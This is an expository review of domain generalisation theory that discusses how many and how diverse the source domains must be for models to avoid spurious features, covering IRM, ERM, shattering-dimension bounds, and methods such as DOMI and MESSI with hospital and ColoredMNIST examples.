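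*Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* explicitly assumes that, within each class, the invariant features vary less than the spurious ones. A penalty based on this assumption raised accuracy from 61.5% for IRM to 85.7% on a version of ColoredMNIST in which the digit determines the label and each of the ten digits has its own usual colour. The original ColoredMNIST violates the assumption because, given the label, colour is more predictable than shape. There the method scored 17.5%, and the four methods it was compared with scored at most 18.4%. None of them had used the target domain for tuning.

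### How many dimensions real spurious features have

ColoredMNIST is an easy case under the linear threshold because its two source domains outnumber its one spurious dimension, colour. IRM's success on ColoredMNIST is therefore not evidence that two domains are enough for photographs.

The number of domains needed depends on how many dimensions the spurious features vary along, not on the number of pixels. A green tint changes every pixel of an image but is only one dimension. Likewise, a hundred measurements of a landscape may all depend on a few underlying factors, such as vegetation and light. If the spurious means in every source and target domain lie in the same three-dimensional space, four suitable domains are enough in the linear model, however many features the network computes. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) give a general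 condition that also requires one more domain than there are spurious dimensions, but fewer can be enough if the variation has a simpler structure.

Rosenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both expect complex data to have far more spurious than invariant dimensions, and fewer domains than dimensions of either kind. Neither group measures the number of spurious dimensions in real data. Zhou and colleagues judge that the spurious signal is strong and has few dimensions in ColoredMNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender. In collections such as DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's suite of image datasets, they judge that the differences between domains are subtler and have many dimensions. They did not count the dimensions, but their judgement fits the design of Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST, since researchers deliberately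 added one spurious feature to each.

The number of spurious dimensions is harder to determine for hospital X-rays. Zech and colleagues found traces of the hospital throughout the image, but these could come from one difference in image processing or from many separate differences in scanners, positioning and patients. If there are many separate differences, a new hospital may bring variation that no earlier one had, and the number of spurious dimensions could grow with the number of domains.

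The problem can also be hard when there are few dimensions. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which two domains identify the invariant direction and a search through all candidates finds it from a moderate number of examples. If a related problem in sparse recovery is as hard as they assume, no efficient algorithm can do the same. In their simulations, typically with twenty features of which four were invariant, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. A computer can try all 4,845 ways to choose four features out of twenty, but exhaustive search is infeasible with the thousands of features in a modern network.

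## How many sampled domains are needed to do well on a new one

Suppose a model works at the ten hospitals that supplied its training data, and its developers want to know how likely it is to work at an eleventh. Statistics can help if all eleven are random draws from one population of hospitals. The learner then only has to find a model that works at most of the hospitals in that population, which doesn't require identifying the invariant features. A spurious feature does little harm if its relation to the label rarely changes between hospitals. The domain sample complexity is the number of randomly drawn source domains needed to find such a model.

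### Hospitals as observations

In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017), Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues use a two-stage sampling model, which they credit to Baxter's work in the 1990s. First a domain is drawn from a population of domains, then examples are drawn from that domain. Their application is flow cytometry, in which a machine measures thousands of individual cells from a patient's blood and a pathologist picks out the cells of one type. Each patient is a domain, and a learner trained on past patients has to classify the cells of the next one.

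In this model, a thousand images from one hospital are a thousand observations of that hospital but only one observation of how hospitals differ. Suppose a classifier's error rate averages 20% across hospitals and varies between them with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A researcher estimates the average from $E$ random hospitals with $n$ images each. The variance of the estimate is

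$$\frac{\sigma^2}{E} + \frac{v}{En},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between hospitals and $v$ is the average variance of a single image's result within a hospital.

| Hospitals | Images from each | Standard error of the estimated average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 points |

More images reduce only the second term. By this count, Zech and colleagues' 158,323 X-rays are three observations, one for each hospital system.

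A theorem by Blanchard and colleagues has the same structure. It limits the gap between a model's average loss on the source domains and its expected loss on a new one. For a common choice of method, and leaving out constants and the confidence level, the limit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log E}{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{E}}.$$

Unlimited data from each domain removes the first term and leaves the second, and halving the second takes four times as many domains. (Their learner also sees the new patient's cells without labels, which makes its task a little easier than domain generalisation as defined here.)

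A few domains also provide only a weak test of a finished model. Suppose a model passes a test at a hospital if its error rate there is below some limit. A model that fails at 45% of all hospitals would still pass at all five of five randomly chosen new ones 5% of the time. To establish with 95% confidence that a model fails at no more than 5% of hospitals, it has to pass at 59 out of 59. The datasets in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed have between three and six domains each.

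### A lower bound on the number of domains

Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, aim to prove that no algorithm can avoid this need for domains. They consider excess error, which is a learner's average error rate over the population of domains minus that of the best possible rule.

The hard instance has $m$ kinds of input, and for all but one, the learner has to find out which label is right in most domains. In each randomly drawn domain, the local label for each kind agrees with this majority label with probability $(1+h)/2$. Examples within the domain follow the local label, with some noise. When $h$ is small, the domains are almost evenly split.

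The theorem also involves the VC dimension $V$ of the candidate rules, a standard measure of their flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight boundaries in a plane can do this for three points but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3. If $m \le V \le E$, the theorem states that even with unlimited data from each domain, the excess error in the worst case is at least

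$$c\,\min\left(\frac{m-1}{Eh},\;\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right)$$

for some constant $c$.

Even unlimited data from each domain doesn't remove the need to sample many domains. Suppose 70% of hospitals label a certain faint shadow as pneumonia and 30% do not. A million X-rays from one hospital show how that hospital labels the shadow, but not how the others do. A learner that follows the majority among 25 random hospitals picks the more common label about 98% of the time. If the split is 52% to 48%, the majority among 25 hospitals is right only 58% of the time, and it takes about 2,500 hospitals to get back to 98%. Choosing the less common label raises average error on these shadows by 40 percentage points in the first case and 4 in the second. Guaranteeing a tenth of the excess error therefore takes a hundred times as many domains, so the number needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ for an excess error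 of $\epsilon$.

The factor $m-1$ in the theorem is less well justified. The proof counts the information in one labelled example per domain, but a learner with unlimited data sees the local label for every kind of input in each domain. If $h=1$, every local label is the majority label, so one domain is enough to learn them all. The excess error is then zero, but the formula still gives a positive lower bound. The factor would be right if each domain contained only one kind of input, because $E$ domains would then amount to $E$ labelled examples.

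Wang and colleagues use the theorem to explain why algorithms do no better than random guessing on ColoredMNIST in DomainBed's tests, but the theorem doesn't apply there. It requires at least as many source domains as the VC dimension of the network, and ColoredMNIST has only two. Even where the theorem applies, its lower bound on excess error is never more than 1.9 percentage points, because the constant in the proof is 1/54 and the rest of the formula is less than 1. The paper's experiments with larger numbers of domains are separate evidence.

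### Average error and failing domains

In the example of the shadow, even the best rule is wrong at 30% or 48% of hospitals. Average error doesn't show how many domains a rule fails in. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) illustrates this with two rules. One has an error rate of 30% in every domain, while the other makes no errors in half of the domains and has an error rate of 50% in the rest.

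| | Good half of the domains | Other half | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Second rule | 0% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

ERM selects the second rule because its average risk is lower. With two equally common labels, that rule is no better than random guessing in half of the domains. More domains make ERM more likely to select the second rule. With 11 random source domains, ERM still selects the first rule about a quarter of the time, when seven or more of them are domains where the second rule fails. With 101 domains, it selects the first rule about 2% of the time.

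Min-max training instead picks the rule with the lowest worst-case error rate across the source domains. It picks the second rule only if every source domain comes from the good half, and with 11 domains the probability of that is 1 in 2,048.

ERM correctly selects the second rule, which makes fewer errors in total. But the average error guarantees success in most domains only if it is very low. If the average is 1%, the error rate can exceed 30% in at most 3.3% of domains. With an average of 25%, that limit rises to 83%.

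### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork and colleagues ask how many random domains a learner needs to achieve an error rate of at most $\tau$ in all but a share $\gamma$ of the population of domains. Their only assumption about how the domains are related is that at least one candidate rule has an error rate of at most $\tau-\alpha$ in every domain, where $\alpha$ is a margin.

The answer depends on how far success in some domains constrains success in others. Let $\tau$ be 30% and $\alpha$ be 10 percentage points, and suppose four candidate rules have these error rates at two hospitals:

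| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Rule 2 | 10% | 40% |
| Rule 3 | 40% | 10% |
| Rule 4 | 40% | 40% |

The rules shatter the two hospitals, meaning that every combination of success and failure at A and B occurs. A rule's success at A therefore doesn't show whether it works at B. Without rule 2, any rule that worked at A would also work at B, so a learner that had found such a rule wouldn't need data from B.

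The rules shatter a set $S$ of domains if, for every subset $T$ of $S$, some rule has an error rate below $\tau-\alpha$ in each domain in $T$ and above $\tau$ in every other domain in $S$. The domain shattering dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set the rules shatter. If every rule has an error rate below $\tau$ in every domain, the dimension is zero, no matter how complicated the rules are.

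The dimension is also small if the domains fall into a few types. Suppose each hospital resembles one of five reference hospitals, meaning that if a rule has an error rate of 30% or less at either of the two, its error rates at them differ by at most 5 points. With the margin of 10 points, the dimension is then at most five, even if there are thousands of hospitals. One type is enough if the same inputs get the same labels everywhere and the mix of inputs varies little. For example, if every kind of input is between 0.9 and 1.11 times as common in each domain as in a single reference domain, a rule with an error rate of 20% in one domain has an error rate of at most 24.7% in any other.

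### The bounds

An example with hospitals as domains shows how the dimension determines the number needed. A single rule that fails at 10% of hospitals passes at all of 50 random ones with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. With a thousand such rules, the chance that at least one passes at every sampled hospital is much higher. For $E$ hospitals, it is at most $1000 \times 0.9^{E}$, which falls below 5% at 94 hospitals. Halving the tolerated share of hospitals where a rule fails, from 10% to 5%, roughly doubles the requirement, to 194.

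A neural network offers infinitely many rules, so this count doesn't apply directly. But what matters is only how many different patterns of passing and failing the rules can produce on the sampled domains. If the rules shattered every set of domains, there would be $2^E$ patterns. With a shattering dimension of $d$, a number that grows roughly as $E^{d\log E}$ is enough for the argument. From this, Dwork and colleagues prove that min-max training fails, with probability at least $1-\delta$, in no more than a share

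$$\gamma = O\!\left(\frac{d\,\log^2 E + \log(1/\delta)}{E}\right)$$

of new domains. Apart from logarithms and a constant, this is the dimension divided by the number of domains. The share of failures falls as $1/E$ and not as $1/\sqrt{E}$ because the learner knows that some rule passes everywhere and can reject any rule that fails once. In Wang, Wu and Zhang's instance with small $h$, no such rule exists, and the learner has to measure which of two imperfect rules is slightly better.

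They also prove a lower bound of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/E$. In their construction, most draws give a domain in which every candidate rule is right, so the learner learns nothing from it. The rest come from $d$ informative domains. Each has two possible versions with largely opposite labels, so no rule does well in both. Suppose there are 40 informative domains that together account for 10% of draws. A sample of 100 domains contains about nine of them. Even with unlimited data from the sampled domains, the learner has no information about the versions of the other 31, and on average it fails in at least half of them, which is about 4% of the population.

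The bounds do not match exactly, because the lower bound applies to a somewhat stricter error limit than $\tau$, and its construction may have to add as many as $d+1$ new domains to the original family. Without these added domains, the lower bound could be false. For example, if every domain has its own separate inputs and the learner knows the whole family in advance, it can work out the best rule without any data.

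### The link to VC dimension

The shattering dimension applies the idea behind the VC dimension to whole domains instead of single inputs. Dwork and colleagues show that the first is at most a constant times

$$V \log(1/\alpha),$$

and that some problems reach this limit. Any set of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the condition for learning within one domain, can therefore also be learned across domains. The number of domains can be much smaller than the number of examples needed within a domain, since the limit ignores any similarity between the domains.

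The proof counts the rules needed to shatter $k$ domains. There must be $2^k$ of them, and any two must differ in error rate by more than $\alpha$ in at least one domain. A sample of about $k/\alpha^2$ examples per domain is enough to reveal all these differences, so each of the $2^k$ rules must label the combined sample differently. But rules with VC dimension $V$ can label $N$ examples in only about $(N/V)^V$ ways, which grows far more slowly than $2^N$, and this limits $k$.

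The margin $\alpha$ is essential. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) studies models that output a set of possible labels. A model succeeds on a domain if the set contains the true label often enough for every class, with no margin between success and failure. With two or more input dimensions, linear classifiers can then shatter any number of domains, so no number of source domains guarantees success on new ones for every possible population.

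Their construction relies on tiny differences between the domains that pass and those that fail, less than 0.002 percentage points with ten domains and a required success rate of 90%. No developer would care about such a difference, and requiring a margin between passing and failing rules the construction out. Restricting the domains also works. Tsibulsky and colleagues prove that, for a given accuracy and set of classes, a number of domains proportional to the number of input dimensions is enough if the inputs in each class have a normal distribution whose covariance matrix differs between domains only in scale.

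### How many examples each domain must supply

Min-max training has to know each rule's error rate in each source domain, because a single bad estimate could decide the choice. According to Dwork and colleagues, estimates within $\varepsilon$ of the truth take on the order of

$$\frac{V + \log(E/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples from each domain. This number rises slightly with the number of domains, since there are more estimates that could go wrong. For the thousand rules and 94 hospitals above, a standard calculation gives about 3,000 labelled images per hospital for estimates within 5 points with 95% probability, or some 285,000 in total. Doubling the number of hospitals raises the requirement per hospital by about 5%.

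Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, arrives at a different relation for ERM. In his formula, the number of examples per domain falls as the number of domains rises, but only to a fixed minimum. With the constants he uses as an illustration and a tolerance of 0.05, it is

$$n \ge \frac{3684}{E} + 100,$$

or about 470 examples from each of ten domains and 140 from each of a hundred. The falling term is plausible for an average, because examples from different domains can make up for one another.

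The proof has a gap, however, because it assumes that one classifier trained on the pooled data has a lower average training loss than separate classifiers trained on each domain. The separate classifiers always do at least as well, since each has to fit only its own domain. If half of the domains label an input 1 and the other half label it 0, no single classifier can have an average error below 50% on that input, no matter how many examples there are. The formula might still be a reasonable guide when one classifier is nearly the best in every domain, but Zheng reports no experiments that test it.

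### Whether real domains are random draws

All these guarantees assume that source and target domains are independent draws from the same population. Blanchard's patients come close to meeting this assumption, because a laboratory's next patient usually arrives in the same way as its earlier ones. The assumption would fail mainly if the laboratory changed its equipment or began to serve a different group. Beery and colleagues' camera locations also come close because they were chosen randomly, which makes their result a fair estimate for similar sites in that region.

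Medical datasets often fit the assumption less well. Dwork and colleagues are motivated by the problem of transferring research from well-funded flagship hospitals to remote communities. Flagship hospitals are not a random sample of all hospitals, so their theorem doesn't cover this case unless the researchers also collect data from remote hospitals in proportion to their numbers. The sampled hospitals may also not be independent. If fifty hospitals belong to five networks, and each network uses the same scanners and labelling rules throughout, the sample is closer to five independent draws than to fifty.

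The guarantee weakens but still holds when the source and target populations differ by a limited amount. Suppose a model fails at 2% of hospitals in the source population, and no kind of hospital is more than ten times as common in the target population as in the source. The model then fails at no more than 20% of target hospitals. The guarantee does not limit failures at kinds of hospital absent from the source population.

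Some bounds include the mismatch explicitly. In *MADG* (2023), the bound on target error has an extra term that disappears if the target distribution is a mixture of the source distributions. A clinic whose patients come from two cities already in the data would meet this condition, but one with a new type of scanner probably would not. Zheng's bound has a similar term for the distance between source and target distributions, and Zheng notes that the learner cannot reduce it without access to the target.

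ColoredMNIST violates the assumption because its creators deliberately reversed the colours in the target domain. Minimising the worst source loss does poorly there, so this result doesn't contradict Dwork and colleagues' theorem.

Even if the assumption holds, a model can succeed in most domains while relying on a shortcut. Suppose a spurious correlation reverses in 2% of domains. A sample of 30 domains contains no reversal 55% of the time, and min-max training may then produce a model that relies on the correlation. That model meets a target of failing in at most 5% of domains, but it fails badly in every domain where the correlation reverses. A developer who needs a low worst-case risk would have to sample one of these rare domains or know in advance that the feature is unreliable.

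### What worst-case bounds say about typical problems

A lower bound of this kind shows that some population of domains is hard for every learner, but not that hospitals or camera locations form such a population. In Wang, Wu and Zhang's construction, the correct labels vary at random between domains, and in Dwork and colleagues' construction, one domain gives no information about another. Real domains usually have much in common. Pneumonia affects the lungs in much the same way everywhere, so a model's success at one hospital is evidence that it will succeed at another.

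The upper bounds hold for every population, but they can be too loose to be useful. Large networks can have VC dimensions in the millions, so the bound based on VC dimension would require more hospitals than exist. The shattering dimension may be far smaller, but Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to compute. Their assumption that one rule works in every domain is also strong. If even a small share of hospitals have unusable labels, no rule has a low error rate everywhere, and the guarantee holds only for an error limit too high to be of much use.

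In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) bound the error on new domains with a different measure, Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a set of rules can fit random labels. They conjecture that the success of a domain generalisation method depends largely on how it balances fit to the source domains against simplicity. They recommend using ERM with regularisation and choosing the regularisation strength by holding out each source domain in turn and testing on it. Unlike a random split of the images, this procedure treats each domain as one observation.

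*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) objects that a later bound of this type treats the space of domains as having no geometric structure. Such a bound ignores how similar domains are, so two hospitals with identical scanners count as much as two with very different ones. Dwork and colleagues' result on types of domain does account for similarity, but to apply it, a developer would need to know how many types of hospital there are and how much the error rates of different models vary within each type. Learning this would require data from many hospitals.

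## Number of domains and diversity of domains

Data from two hospitals with the same scanners, patients and labelling rules give a learner little more information than data from one. Adding a domain helps the learner rule out spurious features only if their relation to the label differs from that in the existing domains. Zhou and colleagues measure this diversity by how much the relation varies and how many independent directions it varies in. They conclude that a few diverse domains can be more informative than many similar ones.

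### Measuring diversity

The separation parameter, $\gamma$, measures how much single features vary. Hold the invariant features fixed at some value $x$, and let $\Delta_j(x)$ be the gap between the highest and lowest average of spurious feature $j$ across the source domains. Then

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \Delta_j(X_{\text{inv}})^2\big]}.$$

In the model behind most of Zhou and colleagues' results, each spurious feature equals the label times some strength, plus noise, and the domains differ only in these strengths. In this model, $\gamma$ is the largest difference in strength between two domains for any one feature. If the strengths are the same in every source domain, the source domains all have the same distribution, and even unlimited data is not enough to identify the invariant features.

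A large $\gamma$ is not enough, because it considers the features one at a time and a learner can combine them. The domain-difference matrix covers combinations. If the vector $\mu^e$ lists the strengths in domain $e$, the matrix is

$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e<e'} (\mu^{e}-\mu^{e'})(\mu^{e}-\mu^{e'})^\top.$$

Let $u$ be the weights of a combination of spurious features, scaled to length 1. Then $u^\top\mathcal{F}u$ is the sum of the squared differences in the combination's strength over all pairs of domains. The smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{F}$ is this sum for the combination whose strength varies least across domains. If it is zero, some combination has the same relation to the label in every source domain, and comparing these domains cannot rule it out.

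In the earlier example, two spurious features have strengths (2, 1) in domain A and (1, 2) in domain B, so their sum has strength 3 in both. The table shows the effect of adding other domains to A and B.

| Source domains | Number of domains | $\gamma$ | Smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{F}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B and 98 domains at (1.01, 2.01) | 100 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| A, B and one domain at (30, −27) | 3 | 29 | 0 |
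| A, B and one domain at (2, −1) | 3 | 3 | 0.79 |

The 98 near-copies of B barely expose the sum as spurious. The domain at (30, −27) is very different from A and B, but it doesn't expose the sum either, because its strengths also add up to 3. The domain at (2, −1) is much closer to A and B but exposes the sum far better, because its strengths add up to 1.

The rank of $\mathcal{F}$ is the number of independent directions in which the domains differ. Two points lie on a line and three in a plane, so the rank is at most the number of domains minus one. Ten domains, however diverse, can differ in at most nine independent directions. This limit is consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold for linear predictors.

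Nobody knows in advance which features are spurious. Zhou and colleagues suggest training an ordinary network, computing the range of each feature's correlation with the label across the source domains, and taking the median of these ranges. If the median is small, they advise collecting more diverse domains before collecting more data from similar ones. However, the median can be large even when some spurious features' correlations with the label do not vary at all. In the source data, these features look the same as invariant ones.

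### Diversity and the amount of data

Low diversity also makes spurious features harder to detect with limited data. Suppose a feature has variance 1 and its average differs by 1 between two domains. With 18 examples from each, the difference is three times its standard error. If the averages differ by only 0.1, the same confidence takes 1,800 examples from each.

Zhou and colleagues' theorem on sample size has the same dependence. With $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are invariant, and $|\mathcal{E}|$ source domains, the critical number of examples per domain is

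$$n^* = C\,\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}.$$

With fewer than half this number, every method has a substantial worst-case error. With more than twice this number, some method has an error that shrinks as the data grow. The paper calls this change a phase transition. Multiplying both sides by $|\mathcal{E}|$ shows that the total number of examples needed does not depend on how many domains they come from. Doubling $\gamma$ cuts the total to a quarter. But the theorem assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{F}$ is at least a fixed multiple of $\gamma^2$, which requires more domains than spurious dimensions.

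In simulations, increasing $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of correctly selected features from 20% to 100%. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 examples raised it from 70% to 100%. The usual set-up had twenty features, four of them invariant, so random selection would achieve 20%.

The theorem doesn't cover this set-up, which usually had four source domains. Four domains can expose at most three of the sixteen spurious directions, but the simulated learner could still succeed because it only had to pick features from a list and could check each one's correlation with the label separately. A network that builds its own combinations of features doesn't have this advantage.

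### Benchmarks with high and low diversity

Zhou and colleagues also compared ERM and IRM on three image datasets in settings that they label low and high diversity. These are the average worst-group accuracies over five runs:

| | ERM, low | IRM, low | ERM, high | IRM, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 54% | 61% | 76% | 84% |
| CelebA | 76% | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 68% | 74% | 84% | 86% |

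Accuracy was higher in every high-diversity setting, but on CelebA and Waterbirds the experiment didn't vary diversity as the theory defines it. In the low-diversity setting, all the domains shared a spurious bias of 0.9, and the high-diversity setting reduced this shared bias to zero. This left hardly any shortcut to learn, so ERM improved as well. If the domains had become more informative, IRM's lead over ERM should have grown, but it shrank from 6 points to 1 on CelebA and from 6 to 2 on Waterbirds. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that bias strength is only a stand-in for $\gamma$.

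The ColoredMNIST experiments varied the difference between domains in the rate at which colour disagrees with the label, from 0 to 0.8. At a difference of 0.8, one domain's rate is at most 20% and the other's is at least 80%. With equal amounts of data from two such domains, colour agrees with the label 40% to 60% of the time in the pooled data, so even ERM gains little from using colour.

IRM also led by 7 points at zero diversity, where the source domains are identical and, in theory, nothing can be identified. Its lead at the highest diversity was 8 points. Most of the lead must therefore come from something other than diversity, perhaps the penalty's general effect on training. These benchmarks are weak evidence that diversity helps a learner identify invariant features, although they show that a weaker shortcut harms performance less.

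### When two domains are enough but the search is hard

Zhou and colleagues prove a conditional hardness result in which two domains identify the invariant features but no efficient algorithm finds them. The result depends on how they construct the data. They start from a prediction problem they assume is hard, in which a few hidden inputs out of many determine what can be predicted about the label. They draw data from this problem in the same way in both domains and add one spurious feature whose relation to the label differs between the domains.

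In this construction, comparing covariances across domains is enough to identify the spurious feature. The hard part is finding the few useful inputs, which would be just as hard with data from a single domain. The result therefore shows that learning an invariant predictor can be hard, but not that comparing domains causes the difficulty.

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. They give the learner the exact covariances in two domains, so there is no sampling error, and ask whether any set of variables has the same nonzero regression weights in both. This problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would also give efficient algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known efficient algorithm. It remains NP-hard even if the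 domains differ enough to identify the answer.

The proof concerns the worst case, so ordinary datasets may be easier. Gu and colleagues also propose an efficient method that works if the variables have a suitable simple structure. The method penalises each variable according to how much including it could make predictions vary across domains. Raising the penalty moves the solution gradually from ordinary pooled regression to the causal predictor.

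### Whether large shifts explain ERM's successes

Carefully tuned ERM often does as well on new domains as methods designed for them. Wang, Wu and Zhang attribute the generally poor results in the field to a lack of training domains. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, object that this doesn't explain why ERM sometimes succeeds with only a few training domains. They attribute these successes to large shifts among the source domains, and Zheng repeats in his later paper that a few domains are enough if the shift among them is large.

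The objection is fair, because we can infer little about easy problems from a worst-case lower bound. But ERM ignores domain labels, so a shift can affect its solution only by changing the pooled data.

Zheng and Teng begin with a regression in which $z_1$ is a cause of $y$ and $z_2$ is $y$ plus noise of variance $c$. They compare three source domains, where $c$ is 1, 2 and 3, with thirty, where it runs from 1 to 30. ERM comes closer to the true model with thirty domains, which they attribute to the larger shift. If the noise in $y$ has variance 1, as in their experiment, the pooled regression gives the spurious feature the weight

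$$\frac{1}{1+\bar c},$$

where $\bar c$ is the average of $c$ over the domains. The weight is 0.33 for the three domains and 0.06 for the thirty. A single domain with $c = 15.5$ would also give 0.06, and thirty domains that all had $c = 2$ would give 0.33. The improvement comes from the noisier spurious feature, and neither the number of domains nor the shift between them matters.

Their ColoredMNIST experiments also change two things at once. When colour disagreed with the label 10% of the time in one source domain and 20% in the other, ERM scored 28.3% in the target domain. When they raised the second rate to 50%, ERM scored 49.5%. This widened the gap between the domains, but it also lowered colour's average agreement with the label from 85% to 70%. Two domains with a disagreement rate of 30% each would have no shift between them, but their pooled distribution would be the same, so ERM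 would get the same result on average.

Zheng and Teng also increased the gap in small steps, from 10 to 55 percentage points, and ERM's target accuracy rose from 28% to 56%. They kept the first domain fixed, so the average disagreement rose with the gap, and their significance tests can't separate the effects of the two.

The shift could matter for IRM, which uses the domain labels. IRM's target accuracy rose from 15.2% to 57.4% between the two main settings, from well below ERM to well above it, as one would expect if a larger difference between the domains made colour easier to reject. However, Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1's choice of predictor can also depend on the average disagreement rate, so a fair test would have to hold that average constant.

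The paper's theory doesn't settle the question either. Its main theorem gives an upper limit on the share of source domains in which a model is far from the correct labels, and the limit falls as a number $\alpha$ rises. But $\alpha$ is only an upper limit on how much the domains differ, so nearly identical domains also satisfy the condition with a large $\alpha$. The theorem is also stated for every possible model, including one that ignores the training data, for which no such guarantee can hold. As stated, it requires at least $2e^{\alpha}+1$ domains, or 42 for $\alpha = 3$, so a larger shift would require more domains, not fewer.

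By another proposition in the paper, ERM finds the invariant predictor if the causal relation between inputs and label is linear and nothing else disturbs it. This holds even for a single domain, so it doesn't depend on shift. The proposition explains ERM's success only on problems where spurious features are harmless.

### Separating diversity from quantity

More domains usually bring more data, so a fair test of diversity has to hold the amount of data fixed. *REVELIO* (2025) compares models trained on several source domains with models trained on the same number of examples from one domain, where the task is to estimate how demanding a person's activity is. More source domains did not improve transfer in general. However, models trained only on driving transferred poorly to the other tasks, and training on several sources instead raised the AUC by 0.25 to 0.51. More data from the same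 mix of domains raised it by only 0.004 on average.

Training on varied domains thus protected against an unlucky choice of source domain, but it didn't ensure good performance on a new one. When driving was the unseen target, the AUC was 0.41, worse than chance.

*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* reports more favourable results on three sets of image datasets. The researchers trained on one, two or three source domains, and then on six, made by mixing the visual style of pairs of domains. The error on the target minus the training error on the sources usually fell as the number of domains rose, with exceptions for photographs in one dataset and clip art in another. This difference can fall simply because the additional domains are harder to fit, even if the model gets no better on the target. In the linear model, an average of two existing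 domains also adds no new direction to $\mathcal{F}$.

### Choosing diverse domains

Some datasets have hundreds or thousands of domains, too many to compare in pairs. In *Diversity Boosted Learning for Domain Generalization with Large Number of Domains*, Leng, Tang and Bian (2022) propose training on a small but diverse selection. They reason that a very different domain eliminates many of the rules that do well on the domains so far, whereas a near-copy of an old domain eliminates almost none.

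The method, called DOMI, works as follows.

1. Train a network to recognise the domain of an image but not its class, the reverse of DANN.
2. Average the network's features over each domain and compute how similar the domains are.
3. Draw a few domains at random, giving each possible selection a probability proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on the selected domains, and use its features in the same way to choose diverse batches of images.

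The determinant makes similar domains unlikely to appear together. For two domains with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$, which is 0.02 when $s$ is 0.99 and 0.75 when $s$ is 0.5.

Leng and colleagues tested DOMI on digits rotated by 15 to 75 degrees, treating each degree as a domain, with upright digits and digits rotated by 90 degrees as targets. With five selected domains, the full method raised the accuracy of three existing methods by 0.7 to 1.9 points over random selection. On photographs of clothing, the gains were 1.2 to 2.6 points. On iWildCam, a large camera-trap dataset, the macro F1 score, an average over species that gives rare ones equal weight, rose from 22.0 to 23.4. These gains are modest, and selection can only use variation already in the collection, so it could not, for example, add an upright digit to the rotated training digits.

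Diversity also has to concern the right features. In Leng and colleagues' toy example, most of the cats are white and indoors, while the lions are tan and mostly on grassland. The table shows how often two shortcuts gave the right answer on six images chosen from twelve:

| How the six images were chosen | Body colour | Background |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 86% | 68% |
| For diverse backgrounds | 85% | 50% |
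| For diverse animals | 77% | 66% |
| For diversity in both | 78% | 49% |

Choosing diverse backgrounds made the background useless as a shortcut but left body colour almost as reliable as before. If the domains are defined by background, a learner could compare any number of them and still identify cats by their white fur.

### Features that only some domains share

Adding domains can also rule out useful features. An invariant feature must meet the invariance condition in every domain, and a feature that is useful in most domains may fail to meet it in one.

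Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, formalise this worry in a theorem. If a representation must have the same distribution within each class in every source domain, the most information it can carry about the label never increases as domains are added, because each new domain adds requirements and removes none. But invariance is often meant to discard some information about the label. In ColoredMNIST, a learner that uses shape instead of colour is less accurate on the source domains but more accurate on the target. The theorem doesn't distinguish this kind of loss from the loss of useful information.

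Nguyen and colleagues' main example has four domains and two features. In the first two domains, feature 1 equals the label and feature 2 is noise. In the other two, the roles are reversed. They argue that a representation invariant across all four domains must discard at least one of the features, while separate representations for the two groups could keep both.

The example is a weaker objection to invariance than it appears. Suppose all values are +1 or −1, and the noise is equally likely to be either. The sum of the two features then has the same distribution within each class in all four domains, and it gives the right label 75% of the time. If the four domains are equally common, no predictor that sees only these two features can do better, because when they disagree there is no way to tell which one is right. If another part of the input revealed the group, a single representation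 could select the right feature each time. It would then always equal the label, so it would also be invariant across all four domains.

The practical problem may be that common penalties don't find such representations. Nguyen and colleagues' method, MESSI, makes the selection explicit with a mixture of experts, a network in which a router decides how much weight each of several smaller networks gets for a given image. A penalty matches each expert's features within each class across pairs of domains. The weight of a pair $(i,j)$ is

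$$\sigma(\alpha\rho_i)\,\sigma(\alpha\rho_j),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the average share of that class in domain $i$ that the router sends to the expert. An expert thus mainly aligns the domains it serves. If $\sigma$ is the usual logistic function, however, the weight never falls below a quarter, so the method relaxes global matching without fully abandoning it.

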